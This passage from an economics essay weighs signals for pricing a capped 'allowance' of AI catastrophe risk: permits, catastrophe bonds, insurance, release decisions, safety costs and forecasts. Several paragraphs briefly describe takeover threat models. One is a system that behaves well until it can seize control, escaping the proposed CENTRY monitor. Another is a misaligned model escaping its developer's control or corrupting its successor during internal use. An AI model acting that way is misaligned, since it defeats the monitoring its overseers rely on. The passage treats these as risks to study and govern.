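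Bids for permits also depend on what companies can earn, which may be much less than the benefit to their customers. As carbon markets show, short planning horizons or fear of a rule change can keep the permit price low while scarcity grows.

A rising permit price would be a sign that the allowance is growing scarce only if the permits were for risk itself. If a government auctioned the right to conduct three large training runs a year, the companies that expected the most profit would win, however dangerous their runs were. A proposal called Plan A has a similar limitation. As *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes it, countries would cap their total production of computing power and robots, sell permits to the highest bidders and let owners trade them. The paper compares this to a tax on capital. The permit price would rise if manufacturers wanted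 more robots, even if AI had become no more dangerous.

### Permits weighted by risk

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Christoph proposes a compromise between counting chips and estimating risk. A regulator would identify high-stakes training runs and cap the computing power available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for each unit of computing power, but independent evaluators would set a multiplier that raised or lowered the number of permits required. A developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

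If the multiplier were exactly proportional to the hazard per unit of computing power, these would be permits for risk. Suppose one run uses ten times as much computing power as another but carries the same total hazard. Its multiplier would be a tenth as high, so both developers would need the same number of permits. Any error in the multiplier makes the number of permits a less accurate measure of risk, and Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm".

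Demand for chips would also affect the permit price by changing the cost of computing power. Suppose the least valuable training run that gets permits is worth $3 billion and needs $2 billion of computing power. Its developer would pay up to $1 billion for the permits. If that computing power cost half as much, the developer would pay up to $2 billion, so the permit price would double with no change in risk. In a severe chip shortage, permits could become worthless because developers couldn't get enough chips to use them all. The price would also fall if developers split their training into pieces small enough to escape the rules, a problem Christoph expects.

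Because Christoph's cap applies to a given period, the permit price would reflect later scarcity only if developers could carry permits forward.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests a weighting method modeled on the rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. Its "Effective Compute-at-Risk" measure starts with a model's training computation and scales it by the model's autonomy and its reach into other systems. The paper points out that bank regulators also rely on estimated risk weights and find them useful. However, the measure scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system seen so far, so when a more autonomous system appears, every older model's score falls even though those models are as dangerous as before. That may suit a regulator watching the frontier, but it would distort a running total of risk.

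### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money, receive a high yearly payment called a coupon, and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil propose the same arrangement for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). They argue that ordinary insurers can't cover extreme AI risks because there is no stable record of past losses and a single disaster could exceed an insurer's capital.

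Under Reti and Weil's proposal, a court award, a measurable event or total losses across the industry could trigger the bonds' payout. Developers with better safety scores would pay lower coupons. Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would demand a further four to six times that amount for bearing an unfamiliar risk, so the coupon would be 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover losses of $350 million to $500 million.

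The coupon fails the scarcity test. It depends on how likely investors think a payout is, and the size of the allowance affects it only through how much risk companies take. If the legislature doubled the allowance, companies would take more risk and the coupon would probably rise, while the rent fell. The opposite would happen as the allowance ran down. In the example without a substitute, society halves its yearly risk-taking in 14 years while the rent doubles. If insured accidents also became half as common, the coupon would fall to between 5 and 7 percent, and an investor might conclude that the problem was going away.

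The bonds also can't cover the catastrophe that the allowance limits, since nobody would be left to collect after extinction. Even for a survivable loss of control, the bonds would provide very little cover. A release that adds 0.002 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe would add $10,000 to the expected payout on $500 million of bonds, while using $100 billion worth of allowance in the earlier example.

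Reti and Weil suggest that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also refuse because, as Reti and Weil note, a large AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares too, so the bonds would lose money when many investors could least afford it. The bonds would be more useful as a source of data on smaller disasters, because investors would want audits and published safety measures before buying.

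### Apocalypse insurance

An insurer could sell cover against human extinction for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay a claim. Some writers on AI risk have therefore proposed "apocalypse insurance", in which developers would pay in advance everyone they put at risk. The payment would compensate people for the danger and give developers a reason to reduce it.

The amounts depend heavily on the assumed risk. At the value of life that Jones uses, a release that added 0.002 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe would cost its developer $200 for each American, or $68 billion in all. One critic of the idea started from a forecast of a 0.38 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its output and spread the expected loss over 77 years. The whole industry would owe about $100 billion a year under those assumptions.

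The same critic argued that a developer could offer people an extra 1 percent of whatever wealth a superintelligent system eventually created, which on paper would more than cover the premium but would make nobody safer. Others objected that no market could set the premium, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, so a regulator would have to choose the probability. Some people would also refuse any sum in exchange for a large risk of death, and if developers needed everyone's consent, one refusal would stop them. Supporters can still defend the principle that people who endanger others should pay for it, and should stop if they can't pay.

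The insurance premium is no better a signal of scarcity than a bond coupon. It charges for damage, so the premium per unit of risk would stay the same if the allowance doubled. But a permit market needs a separate damage charge, and the premium could serve as one. If developers paid both the premium and the permit price, the permit price would measure only the scarcity rent.

### Release decisions

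A regulator that approves some releases and refuses others implicitly puts a price on risk. Suppose that in year five, the least valuable release it approves brings benefits of $6.8 trillion per unit of risk, and the most valuable one it refuses would have brought $6.1 trillion. The regulator's price lies between the two. If the figures in year ten are $8.6 trillion and $7.9 trillion, the price has risen by between about 3 and 7 percent a year. That range includes a discount rate of 5 percent, but it is wide enough that the regulator could also be using the allowance noticeably too early or too late.

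These figures include expected damage, so the regulator has to subtract it to find the rent. If the allowance had been binding and the legislature doubled it, the regulator could approve less valuable releases, and both figures would fall.

The list of refusals would be incomplete, because companies that expected a refusal wouldn't apply. A regulator might also refuse a release for unrelated reasons, such as privacy. Companies would exaggerate the benefits of their models, and there might be only a few releases near the borderline each year. For now there is no list, because no regulator approves releases by comparing their benefits with how much of a risk allowance they use.

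### The cost of reducing risk

The cost of safety work provides another estimate of the price of risk. A developer that must pay for every unit of risk should keep making a model safer as long as removing a unit costs less than the price. The cost of removing the last unit then equals the price. The average cost can be far lower, since in Gan's model the last cuts in risk cost more than twenty times as much as the first.

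Companies know what they spend on safety, but they don't publish how much risk the last dollar removed. The spending is also hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with work on stronger capabilities, and a company could label either kind of work as safety. One of the group's proposals would legally require developers to use a quarter of their computing power for safety. The cost of removing the last unit of risk would then depend on that requirement as well as on scarcity.

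Part of the cost of safety is delay or lost customer services. The regulator should divide these losses by the risk they remove. In Gan's model, this ratio rises at the discount rate. If a six-month delay costs society $30 billion and removes 0.005 units of risk, the implied price is $6 trillion a unit. Safety reviews might lengthen from three months to nine because the allowance is scarcer, but also because the models are more dangerous or the reviewers are short of staff, so the regulator can't infer scarcity from the number of months alone.

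If the regulator is allocating risk well, all these estimates should agree. Suppose developers could remove another unit of risk for $3 trillion, while the regulator is refusing releases worth $7 trillion per unit of risk. The regulator could require the extra safety work and approve another unit's worth of releases, leaving total risk unchanged and society $4 trillion better off. It should continue until the two figures are equal. The same reasoning applies to delay and lost services. If the last month of delay costs more per unit of risk removed than other safety work does, developers should shorten the delay and do more of the other work.

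A gap between the estimates is therefore a sign of waste, which may exist whether or not risk is scarce. Finding this waste doesn't require estimating the damage, because the swap leaves total risk unchanged.

The figures can agree and still all be wrong, because they depend on the same hazard estimates. If assessors overestimated every hazard threefold, all the figures would show a price of $1.67 trillion a unit when the true price was $5 trillion. With damage of $2 trillion a unit, the regulator would conclude that the rent was zero when it was $3 trillion.

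### How much allowance is left

The regulator could watch the remaining allowance and the rate at which companies use it, instead of estimating a price. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of years the allowance would last at the current rate. Oil analysts often calculate the same ratio for reserves.

This ratio can be badly misleading. In the example without a substitute, it is 20 years at the start and still 20 years half a century later, when less than a tenth of the allowance remains.

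The remaining balance is a more useful sign, but a low balance is much less alarming when safer methods are almost ready. In the example, the price with one unit left is $50 trillion if there is no safe substitute, $14.3 trillion if a substitute costs $20 trillion, and $8.3 trillion if one costs $10 trillion.

The regulator also needs to know how much risk companies have already taken, which cannot be measured directly. Even CENTRY, the monitoring system that Banerjee and Raju propose, has to infer risk by predicting how an AI system will interact with its surroundings and comparing the prediction with what happens. That may work for faults that show up in everyday behavior, but a system that behaved well until it could seize control would give CENTRY little evidence of the risk.

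### How widely estimates of AI risk differ

The AI Futures Project's example of a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and Gan also considers a version with 25 percent. Gan cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median answers ranged from 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. In February 2026, a survey of 59 people prominent in AI safety and work on existential risk found a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent. The organizers invited people who already worked on such dangers, and the question covered every cause, not only AI.

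The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022, produced much lower estimates. It encouraged AI experts and people with strong forecasting records to persuade one another over several months. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the forecasters.

The table converts these figures into units of risk, where one unit is a cumulative hazard of 0.001. The estimates cover different events and periods, so part of the spread comes from differences in the questions asked.

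| Estimate | Chance | Units of risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, full-speed takeoff (illustrative) | 75% | 1,386 |
| Gan, lower-risk takeoff (illustrative) | 25% | 288 |
| AI safety survey, any cause, before 2100 (median) | 25% | 288 |
| Survey of AI researchers (medians) | 5–10% | 51–105 |
| Tournament, AI experts, by 2100 (median) | 3% | 30 |
| Tournament, forecasters, by 2100 (median) | 0.38% | 3.8 |

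Whether an allowance of ten units has any scarcity value depends on which group in the tournament is right. If the forecasters are right, AI development might use less than four units this century even without a limit, so the allowance might never bind, in which case the rent would be zero. If the AI experts are right, development would use three times the allowance.

### Are the estimates good enough to use?

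Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such numbers. Forecasters usually estimate risk from past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. For asteroids, scientists can instead combine physics with records of thousands of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and the tournament's participants mostly supported their numbers with speculation that anyone might offer.

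A government also cannot pick out the best forecasters by their records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but the second never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Showing reliably that the first was better would take around a hundred million forecasts on one of the two standard scoring methods and a trillion on the other. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would push the estimates up.

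Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They specifically reject restrictions on AI development. A reader replied that if nobody knows the risk, they can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high. The reply seems right, although it doesn't make any particular estimate more accurate.

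Another reader raised a more serious problem for an allowance. People can estimate how much the climate would warm without any effort to prevent it, but AI risk has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them. A forecast of AI risk for the whole century already includes guesses about future safety work and regulation, so a regulator can't simply divide it among releases. The regulator needs to know how much risk each release would add, given the safeguards its developer has promised.

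Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to produce more specific estimates. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI disasters, including how each could happen and what might stop it. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would then estimate the probability and cost of each scenario. The two groups would repeat the process so that they overlooked fewer possible disasters. The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive cesium over Atlanta, but they didn't have to estimate the probability of the attack. For an AI risk allowance, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

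To choose between two releases, a regulator only needs to know which brings more benefit per unit of risk, so an error that multiplied every hazard estimate by the same factor wouldn't change the choice. But the same error would distort the estimate of how much of the allowance remains, and could hide the fact that it had run out.

A constant error also cancels out of the growth rate of the price, but an error that changes over time does not. At 5 percent a year, the rent takes 22 years to triple. If assessors gradually came to overestimate hazards threefold over those 22 years, the measured rent would not rise. This assumes that damage is charged for separately and correctly, or that there is none. Experts already disagree by much more than a factor of three. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, a factor of 48.

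Averaging assessors' estimates can help, but detecting slow growth this way takes many assessors. Suppose each assessor is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent. To distinguish ten years of growth at 5 percent from no growth with reasonable confidence, a regulator would need about 39 assessors at the start and another 39 at the end. Real assessors read the same papers and share many assumptions, so even 39 might not be enough. It would be better to have the same assessors judge both dates by the same method, since any constant bias would cancel out.

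### Who could collect the data

By late 2026, outside assessors had gained much better access to AI companies. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, and to January dates for control standards and board reviews. The agreement is voluntary, and Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing the deadline.

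In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, roughly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove certain kinds of confidential information from them.

Those removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could still publish their main conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together, so greater access doesn't guarantee a precise estimate.

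METR also gave its verdict in words, which a regulator can't subtract from an allowance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were "low", but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The AI Futures Project criticizes an earlier METR report for containing no numerical risk estimates.

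METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has a useful format. Four developers shared their most capable internal models with METR, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. Tracking an allowance would require the same kind of regular, company-wide assessment, with estimates of the probability of catastrophe added.

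Company-wide access matters because developers use up allowance before they release anything. The AI safety organization Apollo Research warns in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could start running outside its developer's control, or corrupt its successor, while still in internal use. Tests of the finished model just before release would come too late.

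OpenAI has chosen shorter and narrower arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Studies this short could check a hazard estimate at one point in time but couldn't track a price that changes by 5 percent a year.

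Assessors with good access could already measure how much computing power a company diverted from customers for safety, how long it delayed a model and how much it spent on safeguards. They would then have to estimate how much risk each step removed, and companies would press them for favorable estimates. The AI Futures Project warns that nobody could prove such an estimate was biased, whereas a false claim about computing power is easier to expose.

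Anthropic says it cannot publish some information about its computing power and training because the information is commercially sensitive. Assessors could keep such information private by calculating the cost of the last unit of risk removed at each company and publishing only an index of that cost, set at 100 in the first year. They should also publish changes in their hazard estimates, so that outsiders could tell whether the index rose because safety became more expensive or because the assessors revised their estimates.

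### Ranking the candidates

Release decisions rank first among the signs because they show directly what society gives up by not taking more risk. The cost of the last unit of risk removed is a close second. It depends less on companies' claims about benefits, and assessors could start collecting it now, but rules that require a fixed amount of safety work can distort it. The best available evidence of growing scarcity would be the forgone benefits and this cost rising together faster than the discount rate, while the assessors and their methods stayed the same.

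A permit price ranks third, but it could rank first in a trusted market with a separate charge for damage, because it would add what companies privately know about the value of their projects. The ranking leaves out forecasts of catastrophe because they measure danger rather than scarcity, although every signal in the first four rows depends on estimates of hazard.

| Rank | Signal | Effect of doubling a binding allowance | Available in December 2026? | Main source of error |
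|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benefit per unit of risk at the last release approved and the first refused | Falls | No | Exaggerated benefits, missing refusals |
| 2 | Cost of the last unit of risk removed, including delay and lost services | Falls | Costs partly, risk removed no | Fixed safety requirements |
| 3 | Price of a tradable risk permit | Falls | No | No charge for damage, fear of rule changes |
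| 4 | Allowance left and rate of use | Both rise | No | Wrong estimates of past risk, unknown cost of substitutes |
| 5 | Price of a risk-weighted computing permit | Falls only if the regulator issues more permits | No | Demand for chips |
| 6 | Catastrophe bond coupons and insurance premiums | Probably rise | No bonds or cover for extinction | They price expected losses |
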